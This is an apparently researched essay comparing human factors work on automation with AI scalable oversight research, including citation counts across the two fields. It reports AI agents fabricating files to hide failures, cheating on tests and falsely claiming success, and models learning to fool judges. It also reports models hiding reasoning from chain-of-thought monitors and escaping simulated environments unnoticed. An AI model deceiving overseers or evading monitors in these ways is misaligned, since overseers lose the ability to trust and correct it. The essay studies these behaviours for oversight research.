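Debate is an attempt to get around Bainbridge's conclusion by having a capable AI opponent lead the judge to one small point that the judge can settle. This goes further than Bainbridge's section on monitoring, which proposes extra alarms but not a second computer that disputes the first one's decisions. So far, though, debate has helped human judges only modestly.

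### Displays and monitors that need checking

Operators may have to use a screen to check the same computer that controls it. Bainbridge asked how they would know whether the computer was working, or how they would take over if it obviously wasn't. She also warned that operators who are used to computer-generated displays may be in serious trouble if the displays disappear in an emergency.

People who supervise an AI agent are in a similar position when they read its plan before it starts and its summary afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, for instance by fabricating files.

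One proposed remedy is to compare the agent's account with the raw record of its actions. The record serves the same purpose as the directly wired displays that Bainbridge favoured. But an operator can take in a few important gauges at a glance, whereas an agent's record may be too long for anyone to read.

Developers therefore often give the reading to another model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the monitor is now usually a second advanced model that reviews the first one's actions and reasoning. That raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails.

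Extra alarms help most when their failures are unrelated, as in the earlier example of two alarms that fail together only once in a million emergencies. If a tenth of each alarm's failures instead have a cause that disables both, the two will fail together about once in 10,000 emergencies, a hundred times as often.

AI models probably share many such causes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models may have the same training data, training methods and even weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. They imagine ten AI-written papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they provide little more evidence than one.

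Industrial plants have shared causes of failure too, such as a power cut that silences every alarm. An engineer can trace the wiring and install a second supply, but it is much harder to find out which mistakes two AI models have in common.

### Following the machine's reasoning

Bainbridge wanted computers to use methods that their operators could follow. The nearest equivalent today is the chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, because it is in human language. They called this opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider how development decisions might affect it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more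 effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

A model's written reasoning matches a plant computer's display less closely than it seems. Engineers wrote the plant computer's method, so a display could show its actual steps. A model's written reasoning is one of its outputs, and the model may do some of the work without writing it down. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that what agents write doesn't always reflect what drove their actions. The reasoning can also run to tens of thousands of words, so even when people can follow each step, they often can't keep up.

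Findings from late 2026 suggest that written reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines two abilities that could make models harder to monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models with better initial training in predicting text were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to a model's internal design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it wrote. Wang and colleagues describe these abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

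AISI found similar trends when it tested models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models could solve harder mathematics problems without written working and were better at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. The site also reports that, when instructed to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment, recent models more often escaped without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions.

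AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The omission test shows only what models can do when instructed, not how often they do it in ordinary use. But the change has been quick. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over their reasoning.

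Bainbridge expected automated systems to be somewhat less efficient if they used methods people could follow, and AI developers now face the same tradeoff. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) discusses a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum, an industry body, treats readable reasoning as one consideration that others may outweigh. Competition makes it harder to choose readable reasoning, because a developer who accepts a weaker model may lose customers to one who doesn't.

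OpenAI's Astra shows that developers who see the danger may still end up with models whose reasoning is harder to read. Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. They tried it on three experimental models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and monitoring improved for all three. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, which can teach the model to hide things from the monitor. If it also works on the most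 capable models, developers could keep an efficient method and use extra training to make the reasoning readable.

### The case for continuity

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argues that the old problems arise whether automation follows written rules or has learned from data. People lose skill, engagement and situation awareness because both kinds of automation change their job. She expects Bainbridge's ironies to apply as long as people have to correct an AI system's shortcomings.

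She adds five ironies of AI. Several concern how hard it is to understand a system that learns. Users have to work out for themselves what it can do, and if it keeps learning, it can change without their noticing. Its biases are usually hidden from its developers as well as its users. A chatbot's fluent answers also leave out clues that people normally use to judge information, such as where it came from, how old it is and whether other evidence conflicts with it.

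Endsley argues that people often don't know when they understand a situation poorly, so they don't know when to compensate by paying more attention. In a review of 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situation awareness were only very weakly related to objective measurements of it. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported becoming more complacent.

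Her account fits many people who use AI at work. For example, the freelancers in Recchia's study became more confident in wrong answers after researching them. But one of her ironies, that AI is "still not that intelligent", is now out of date. In 2023 she argued that AI would not fully take over tasks, partly because people were better at handling new situations. By late 2026, models could solve difficult competition mathematics problems without writing down their working.

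This matters because much of her advice is about helping people make up for the machine's weaknesses. She wants AI systems to explain their recommendations, show how confident they are and hand over control early enough for people to understand the situation. That makes sense when people can judge well enough once they have the right information. Scalable oversight researchers are mainly concerned with cases where people can't, even with that information.

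### What the earlier work lacked

The strongest reason to consider AI oversight a new problem is that training can make an AI's mistakes harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of models is safe. They assume that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging this research, but still expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers, because developers have trained the agents to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the mistakes that evaluators catch, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones that evaluators miss.

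Suppose a model makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones in a batch of work. Evaluators catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. For simplicity, assume each round of training reduces each kind of mistake by the share evaluators catch.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share of all mistakes that evaluators catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 55% |
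| After one round | 10 | 80 | 28% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 64 | 21% |

The model makes a third as many mistakes as before, and the evaluators are as good as ever, but they now catch about one mistake in five instead of more than half. Anyone who relies on their past record will expect them to catch far more than they do. The problem would be worse if a subtle mistake made an answer more convincing than a correct one, because training would then make that mistake more common.

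Ordinary engineering has a weaker version of this effect, because engineers fix only the faults they find. But nobody repeatedly adjusted a plant computer to win its operators' approval. Even the robot arm that Sheridan described only repeated a movement its operator had taught it.

Bowkis and colleagues support this part of their case mostly by argument. They also cite developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These tests show that models produce misleading work, but the developers caught it. Kenton and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence, since their model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell, but the judge in that experiment was another AI model rather than a person.

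Models may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for whether a model is "scheming", which means pursuing a hidden goal. The agent puts "scheming" in the name of the test file, which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. The mistake is easy to correct, but a human researcher would be unlikely to make it, so a reviewer may never check the file name.

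Deception is another difference, although older machines could also mislead people. The autopilot that masked a Boeing 747's loss of engine power was working as designed, and engineers who understand such a problem can add a warning. Pilots also had no reason to suspect that an altimeter would be accurate only during inspections. A model that can predict which failures its overseer will check for could conceal the others and adapt when the checks change. According to 凤凰网科技, one of the models AISI tested wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

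Deception makes AI oversight harder, but the problem would be partly new even without it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that honest agents can produce misleading research because the people who trained them could not recognise certain mistakes.

The stakes may also be higher than in one aircraft or plant. Airlines can learn from a crash and modify the rest of the fleet. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot rely on this kind of correction if an overconfident safety assessment leads them to release a dangerous model, because the first clear evidence of the mistake could be a catastrophe.

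This is the most speculative difference, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute how much risk such systems pose. If dangerous behaviour first causes small incidents, developers may be able to learn from them as airlines did. Human factors researchers also considered failures too severe to learn from, and Bainbridge advised against building some plants at all.

Human factors research is therefore a good guide to the work of a radiologist who checks a finished system's reports, but a poorer guide to that of an evaluator whose ratings train the system, particularly if the system is more capable than the evaluator. Many users now do both jobs. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions: in aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises actions, and in machine learning the person's responses help train the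 system. Someone who clicks "approve" on an AI agent's plan may be doing all three at once.

### What scalable oversight leaves out

Research on scalable oversight mostly treats the human judge as fixed. Bowkis and colleagues observe that existing methods assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each small question. They doubt this because some of those questions are fuzzy too. Human factors researchers would add that the same person may answer differently at the end of a long shift.

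The effect of fatigue depends on how capable the model is. The evaluator in the earlier calculation improves on any model that is right less than about 86 per cent of the time. If fatigue lowers the share of wrong answers this evaluator rejects from 60 to 45 per cent, that threshold falls to about 82 per cent. This is a real loss, but even when fully rested, the evaluator would not be useful for correcting ordinary answers from a model that is right 95 per cent of the time.

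Researchers preparing for very capable models therefore have some excuse for ignoring fatigue. The excuse is weaker when people can judge an agent's actions well but have to approve them all day. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Skill loss over many years could undermine the research. The experts who assess the results of sandwiching experiments mostly learned their subjects before AI could do the work for them. If their successors rely on AI throughout their training, researchers may struggle to find people who can provide the correct answers. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plants that were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. There is still little evidence, however, that AI causes skill loss over years.

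Bainbridge also considered how monitoring affects workers' health and status. She thought the worst jobs included those that were very boring and carried great responsibility, but gave workers no chance to acquire or maintain the skills they needed. Workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring might insist on high pay as the last symbol of their former status. She cited a preliminary 1979 study in which operators had less stress and better health when they could control the process well and had coherent information about it. The study showed only a correlation, but she noted that stress leads to errors and that poor health and low job satisfaction lead to absenteeism.

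The proposals for debate and amplification specify what a judge sees and decides, but not who employs the judge or what happens to a judge who delays a product. These details can change the verdict. For example, a rater who is paid a fixed amount per answer earns less by checking carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who benefit when AI output is approved should not oversee it, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage checking. They also want employers to measure how well people oversee AI, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data in performance reviews.

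Bowkis and colleagues warn that the volume of AI-written research may push reviewers to work too fast, and they suggest choosing and training judges carefully and giving them better interfaces. But they expect these measures to be insufficient, because human judgement has limits that good working conditions cannot remove.

### When tired approval becomes training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that combines the concerns of both fields. As overseers become tired or detached, they approve work without examining it properly. If developers treat these approvals as evidence of success in training, the system may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Overseers then examine the work even less carefully, which makes their approvals even less reliable for training.

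Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" loop. Some evidence supports most of its links, but nobody has shown the whole loop occurring.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People check less carefully as they tire or get used to a system | Experiments support this for older automation. For AI agents, much of the evidence is users' own reports. |
| Developers treat careless approvals as success | Developers train models on human feedback and often judge agents by completion and disapproval rates. How many careless approvals end up in training is unknown. |
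| Training makes the output easier to approve | Kenton and colleagues' model learned to fool its judge, which was another AI model. |
| Output of this kind weakens people's checking | Users have mistaken fluent writing and the presence of citations for accuracy, and have trusted flattering models more than less flattering ones. |
| The cycle repeats and gets worse | None yet. |

A model would not necessarily learn bad habits just because some of its raters were tired. Suppose alert people approve 90 per cent of correct plans and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and tired people approve everything. If half the ratings come from tired people, correct plans get 95 per cent approval and wrong ones 70 per cent. The training signal is weaker, but correct plans are still approved more often.

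The loop is more dangerous if fatigue changes which plans people prefer. Suppose alert people approve 90 per cent of long, correct plans and 40 per cent of short, confident plans that are wrong. Tired people approve only 40 per cent of the correct plans, because they don't want to read them, and 95 per cent of the wrong ones. If half the ratings come from tired people, the correct plans get 65 per cent approval and the wrong ones 67.5 per cent. Training will then favour the wrong plans, even though alert people still prefer the correct ones.

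Developers could weaken the loop by discounting approvals that people give too quickly, or by independently checking a sample of approved work. They could also replace human raters with AI models, which do not get tired. But Mitchell and colleagues think this would make human feedback even less dependable for correcting the system. AI judges can also have consistent blind spots of their own.

Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for the loop by tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. Researchers would also have to show that approvals from tired users had changed the model in later training, since a link between fatigue and output could arise just because tired users ask for shorter answers.

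## How seldom do the two literatures cite each other, and why?

Mitchell and colleagues drew on both aviation research and work on AI to describe that loop. Researchers on scalable oversight have seldom combined the two fields in this way. The table below covers 433 references from six central papers published between 2016 and 2025. Only four are to human factors research, and all four are in the same paper.

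### Six reference lists

| Paper | References counted | Human factors research | Research on decisions made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 paper that listed scalable oversight as a research problem | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| The 2018 proposal for debate | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Christiano and colleagues on amplification (2018) | last 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Leike and colleagues on reward modelling (2018) | first 110 | 0 | 0 |
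| The 2022 sandwiching experiment | 31 | 0 | 5 |
| Recchia and colleagues on confirmation bias (2025) | 70 | 4 | 12 |

The third column counts studies and reviews of how people perform with automated equipment. The fourth counts research, much of it from computer science, on people who make decisions with an AI system's help.

Recchia and colleagues are the exception. They cite two reviews of automation bias, an empirical study of it and a chapter from a book on decision-making in aviation, but not Bainbridge or the cockpit experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. They write that researchers have "rarely investigated" automation bias and confirmation bias in scalable oversight, which is consistent with the other five reference lists.

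Two of the counts cover only part of a reference list. The count for Leike and colleagues stops at Lehman in alphabetical order, so it would include Bainbridge, Endsley or Fitts but not Parasuraman or Sheridan. The count for Christiano and colleagues starts at Cai, so it would miss Bainbridge. The true total could therefore be slightly higher than four.

The 2016 paper came close to the older literature but cited nothing on the people who supervise industrial processes. It cited two articles from *Automatica*, the journal that had published Bainbridge: a 1988 survey of ways to detect changes in signals and a 1999 article on controllers. It also praised a project that had mathematically verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and it described machine-learning control of industrial processes, which was Bainbridge's subject, as a realistic prospect.

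The researchers who proposed debate drew on psychology, but none of their 33 references concerns how people work with machines. Seven concern how people reason, including a study of whether rushing makes people more likely to judge an argument by its conclusion.

A few reference lists with no human factors research would not be surprising even if the field were a regular source. If one reference in 100 were to human factors research, a list of 170 would still contain none about 18 per cent of the time. The 363 references outside Recchia's paper would together contain none only about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than the 3 per cent figure suggests, because the calculation treats every reference as an independent choice and the same two researchers helped write three of the six papers.

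The six papers are also not a random sample. They are prominent, and four date from 2018 or earlier, so the count better reflects how the field began than what its researchers read now. It also covers only AI papers citing human factors research, not the reverse. Human factors researchers do write about AI, as Endsley did in 2023, but she treats it mainly as a new kind of automation for people to supervise at work.

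### A better-studied divide

Two larger studies examine how AI safety researchers relate to AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. Neither study covers human factors, but both help show how unusual its separation from AI safety is.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field.

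The two groups overlap more than one would expect from that figure. By Roytburg and Miller's scoring, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller's evidence that contact between the two fields depends on a few people is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. Most of the concentration arises because a few people in the network write with many others, whatever their subject.

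A different test gives clearer evidence of separation. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 per cent when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were random.

None of this measures citation, since researchers can read and cite people they never write with. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method does not capture such influence. They also left out preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. Later papers still cite the first five papers in the table above as preprints, so the study omits much of the central work on scalable oversight.

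Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked instead at what papers discuss. They used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how much each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 per cent as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163 papers, 59 tried to bridge the fields and 32 attacked the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they give their lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field. Someone writing about a narrow technical problem may have no reason to mention it. For the same reason, the zeros in the reference lists may not reflect deliberate refusal.

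These studies make the neglect of human factors less puzzling. AI ethics researchers study the same machines as AI safety researchers, and often work at the same universities and attend the same conferences. Human factors researchers have their own journals and began decades earlier with different machines. If AI safety researchers seldom engage even with AI ethics, we need not assume any special hostility to explain why they seldom cite work on cockpits.

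Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that fields which work side by side without engaging may "rediscover" each other's concepts, though they did not measure whether this happens.

### People as part of the procedure

The simplest explanation is that the two fields were studying different things. Human factors researchers study human performance. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Studying People to Study AI* that scalable oversight researchers do use human participants, but treat them as parts of an evaluation procedure. Similarly, in training from human feedback, the person supplies a signal and is not the subject of the research.

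The 2016 paper discusses what an AI system should do in a situation unlike any it had trained on. One natural option is to ask a person, although there might not be time. The paper also discusses what the system should ask, and what it could safely do while it waits for a decision. Bainbridge, by contrast, was concerned with whether the person would be ready to take over at short notice.

Amplification is another example. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a program replaced the person who breaks hard questions into easier ones, and it did this between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task. At one minute per question, the largest task would take a person 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more examples. They treated this as a question of how much data the method needs, while a human factors researcher would also ask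 how well a person breaks down questions in the tenth week.

The reference lists fit this explanation. Only two of the six papers report experiments with human participants, and these are the only two that cite research on people working with machines. But they are also the two most recent, so a general change in what researchers in the field read could explain the pattern equally well.

Some of the field's founders saw early on that they would need to study people. By 2018, colleagues of the researchers who proposed debate had informally tried it with human debaters. In 2019, Geoffrey Irving, who had helped devise debate, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with Amanda Askell. According to Recchia and colleagues, Irving and Askell considered human biases an important source of uncertainty about whether debate would favour the truth. Irving and Askell also anticipated the sandwiching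 design.

Their title invited social scientists, and the biases they worried about affect how people judge arguments, so control-room specialists would have had less reason to think the paper was meant for them. The response was also slow. Six years later, Recchia and colleagues still found little experimental work on such biases in scalable oversight. The debate experiments by Carro and Liu in October 2026 suggest this has begun to change.

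### Studies of people cost time and money

Bo and colleagues asked AI researchers why they don't do more research with people. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents rated how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). The table gives the averages for all respondents and for the 32 whose main work was technical.

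| Barrier to research with people | Technical researchers | All respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Among these seven, practical obstacles come first and doubts about the value of such research come last. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but lost a grant and could not run it. Researchers at companies and non-profits also said they had no formal ethics board to approve experiments on people.

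That comparison exaggerates the usual difference, because research with people does not have to be expensive. In the long-story part of the sandwiching experiment, five people each answered 200 questions, with at most five minutes per question. At $20 an hour, the minimum rate their employer paid, their time would have cost about $1,700. Designing the experiment and managing the participants would have added to that.

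Cost can explain why researchers don't run experiments, but not why they don't cite existing ones, which they could read for almost nothing. Cost probably affects citation indirectly. Researchers who are about to test 100 people have to find out how others have done it, and will come across earlier results on the way, while those who plan to use a second AI model as the judge can skip that reading.

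Habits within the field add to the effect. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the other groups. One student, whose supervisor cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, described slipping other interests into a doctorate that still had to look like ordinary AI research. Others said their mentors had discouraged work with human participants.

Bo and colleagues also asked how useful different methods would be for studying four risks. For a serious existing risk, sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting, rated methods that involve people 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Technical researchers' preference for these methods was 0.32 points smaller, and everyone's was 0.33 points smaller for future risks. By these estimates, technical researchers' preference was only 0.09 points for serious future risks. Much of the work on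 scalable oversight concerns such risks.

The loss of human skills was another of the four risks. Respondents considered it more imminent than human extinction but less serious. This may help explain why few AI safety researchers follow up Bainbridge's argument about unused skills, even if they have heard of it.

The survey has two weaknesses as evidence here. The researchers asked about research with people in general, not about human factors specifically. They also recruited mainly through a conference that brings together safety and ethics researchers, and people who volunteered for an interview probably already liked research with people. The most sceptical technical researchers may therefore be missing, and if so, doubts about usefulness matter more than the table suggests.

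### Similar results under different names

Researchers may also miss each other's work because they use different words. Debate research often compares debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and became less accurate as a result. A psychologist would recognise this as close to automation bias, but a search for that term might not find the experiment.

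The names also reflect a difference in design. A consultant usually has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right half the time. Skitka's flight aid was usually right, which made following it a much better strategy. "Open consultancy", in which the model chooses which answer to defend, is closer to Skitka's experiment. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges with a scalable oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a leading model.

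A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines made a similar point about language in a 2026 online post. The engineer had worked in both systems safety and AI, and thought that the vocabulary differed more than the failures did. Systems safety overlaps with human factors research and tries to prevent accidents that arise from the way equipment, people and organisations interact. The engineer's team tries to imagine how a machine might follow an instruction in the most literal and inconvenient way possible, a failure that AI researchers call "specification gaming".

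Different vocabulary makes earlier work harder to find, but it can't be the whole explanation, because "human oversight", "trust" and "reliance" are ordinary terms in both literatures. Recchia and colleagues found the research on automation bias once they had decided to study how people defer to a model. Researchers who had not asked that question would have found it harder to know that such work existed.

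### Where each field started

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether a machine far more intelligent than people would escape human control. They also credit the effective altruism movement, which treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. Human factors researchers started from accidents that had already happened to pilots of ordinary ability whose controls were badly placed.

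The early papers offer some support for this. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cited 11 works in a paragraph on what it called the futurist community, including books and articles by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Leike and colleagues thanked people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for discussing their ideas. "AI Safety via Debate" thanked participants at a retreat organised by the same institute. People who had read similar work thus helped to shape several of the founding papers, which makes it easy for a whole field to miss the same literature.

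But the 2016 paper also distanced itself from the futurists. It set out to study practical problems in existing machine learning systems, and most of its references are to technical work on machine learning and statistics. The researchers' training in machine learning explains what they read better than philosophy does, though philosophy may explain why they cared about the problem.

The way AI safety researchers publish may have preserved the gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, and that its researchers often release new work as preprints or blog posts. A journal editor can send a paper to a reviewer from another field, who may point out a missing literature, whereas researchers who post preprints get comments mostly from people who already follow their work. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested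 it.

Peer review alone would not have been enough to connect the two literatures. Roytburg and Miller studied peer-reviewed conference papers and still found few links between safety and ethics. AI safety researchers also knew of Bainbridge's journal, *Automatica*, since the 2016 paper cites two articles from it.

### Rejected or never considered?

AI safety researchers may know about the older methods but doubt that they apply. When the systems safety engineer talked with AI organisations, people there remained sceptical that methods from aviation or nuclear power would transfer.

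The engineer blamed both sides. Many safety professionals assume that their existing methods will work on AI without much change, and some refuse to accept that advanced AI poses a serious risk. In the engineer's view, AI safety researchers are right to reject that assumption but sometimes dismiss everything the older industries know about checking dangerous systems.

This is one practitioner's account, and it overstates the separation in at least one respect. The engineer knew of no meaningful use of systems safety methods in AI safety, and wanted AI developers to adopt a method from older industries by producing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. But Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, co-authored by Irving, that sketches a safety case based on debate, and they credit that paper with drawing attention to the biases of human judges.

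Doubts about whether human factors findings transfer to AI oversight also have some basis, because AI models differ from plant computers. A researcher could reasonably read Bainbridge and decide that her remedies would not help.

If researchers had often examined the older field and rejected it, their papers should show some trace of that. The 2016 paper does so for formal verification, citing the work on aircraft collision avoidance and explaining that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning systems. It does not mention research on operators. Across the first five lists, this silence suggests that most of the researchers never considered the older field.

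### Findings that arrived by another route

Some of the older findings have reached scalable oversight through human–computer interaction, the branch of computing that studies how people use software. The 2022 sandwiching paper cites five works on how people make decisions with AI. One is a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations from an AI system tended to make people trust it too much. They also found that people and AI did worse together when people saw the AI's answer before trying the question themselves.

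Researchers on automation bias would recognise both results. Participants in the sandwiching experiment found something similar without drawing on any literature: it was useful to ask the chatbot for separate facts before asking for its answer. One noted that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

Recchia and colleagues draw on more of this research, including a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

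But this route has also slowed AI researchers down. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, whose researchers develop ways to show why a model gave a particular answer. Many of them assumed that these explanations would help people work with AI, but experiments later showed that explanations could increase over-reliance and lead to worse decisions. Bo and colleagues fear that AI safety researchers will repeat this mistake on a larger scale.

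Together, the sandwiching paper and Recchia and colleagues cite 20 different works on human factors or on decisions made with AI. Judging by their titles, most are about advice, explanations, trust or how well people and AI perform together. None of the titles mentions vigilance, loss of skill or taking over from a machine that has failed. AI oversight researchers have thus begun to learn from studies of how people respond to a single piece of advice, but much less from studies of people who supervise a machine for hours or years.

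## Would the AI oversight problem have been recognised without AI safety researchers?

If two fields describe the same problem but seldom cite each other, they may have discovered it separately. In that case, someone else might have found it without AI safety researchers. That inference depends on how common independent discovery is and whether the two fields discovered the same problem.

### Discoveries that happen more than once

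The American sociologist Robert Merton thought that scientific discoveries were normally made independently by more than one scientist. *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) calls these "multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post that quotes the paper, mentions his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton claimed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have happened only once. In his view, a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, speeding up discoveries that others would eventually have made.

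In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) counts a finding as a multiple discovery even if one scientist unknowingly repeats what another found years before, so the 33 years between Bainbridge's paper and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" don't rule this case out. He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem.

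Recent evidence broadly supports Merton. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) analysed more than 40 million journal articles and concluded that breakthroughs tend to be made more than once. But it also found that repeated discovery follows a long-tailed distribution, which Merton's statistical model did not predict, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular case.

Merton's theory is also hard to test. John Hedley Brooke explains in the London Review of Books that Merton regarded single discoveries as forestalled multiples, meaning that someone else would have made them if the first discoverer had not. If Darwin had not published the theory of natural selection, Wallace would have. This is plausible in Darwin's case, but under Merton's view a discovery made once fits the theory as well as one made twice. Lists of multiples also leave out anything that nobody has discovered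 yet.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a narrower version of the idea, that several people are likely to have the same thought once it is "close" to existing knowledge. For AI oversight, the question is then how close other people already were to recognising the problem.

### Did the two fields discover the same thing?

Two groups recognised a problem independently if they described the same mechanism, neither took it from the other or from a shared source, and both went on to work on a solution. The last condition rules out passing remarks, which a determined reader can find in almost any large literature.

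Bainbridge and the AI safety researchers describe partly the same mechanism, since both considered that people may lack the time or the ability to check a machine. If the researchers had read Bainbridge in 2016, they would have found her argument about ability two years before they wrote about tasks "beyond human scale". She did not discuss what happens when a machine learns from a person's mistaken ratings.

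The reference lists of the early papers suggest that the researchers did not borrow from human factors research, although people can absorb an idea without citing it. The usual methods for finding multiples work poorly here. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, recalls that one aim of his Science Citation Index was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication. He often found it by looking for papers that cited the same works, but this method fails when two papers share no references. Li and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, because it relies on finding papers that displace the same earlier reference.

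### A possible common source

Both fields could also have taken the idea from an older source, most obviously the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an essay in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand what a fast machine was doing only after it was too late to intervene. For example, a factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum production could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

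Wiener compared operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. An operator with a working off switch may likewise not know when to use it. Wiener also thought that automatic programming would leave designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reached its conclusions. This is close to Bainbridge's account of an operator who has to take over with very little information.

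Another part of the essay is closer to AI safety. Wiener expected that engineers would train military machines on war games, since nobody could give them enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. The cleaning robot that hides dirt under the rug makes the same kind of mistake.

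If researchers in both fields got the problem from Wiener, their agreement is weaker evidence that others would have found it. But similarities to Wiener's essay do not show that anyone borrowed from him. Fitts and colleagues had already warned in 1951, nine years before the essay, that people would be poor monitors.

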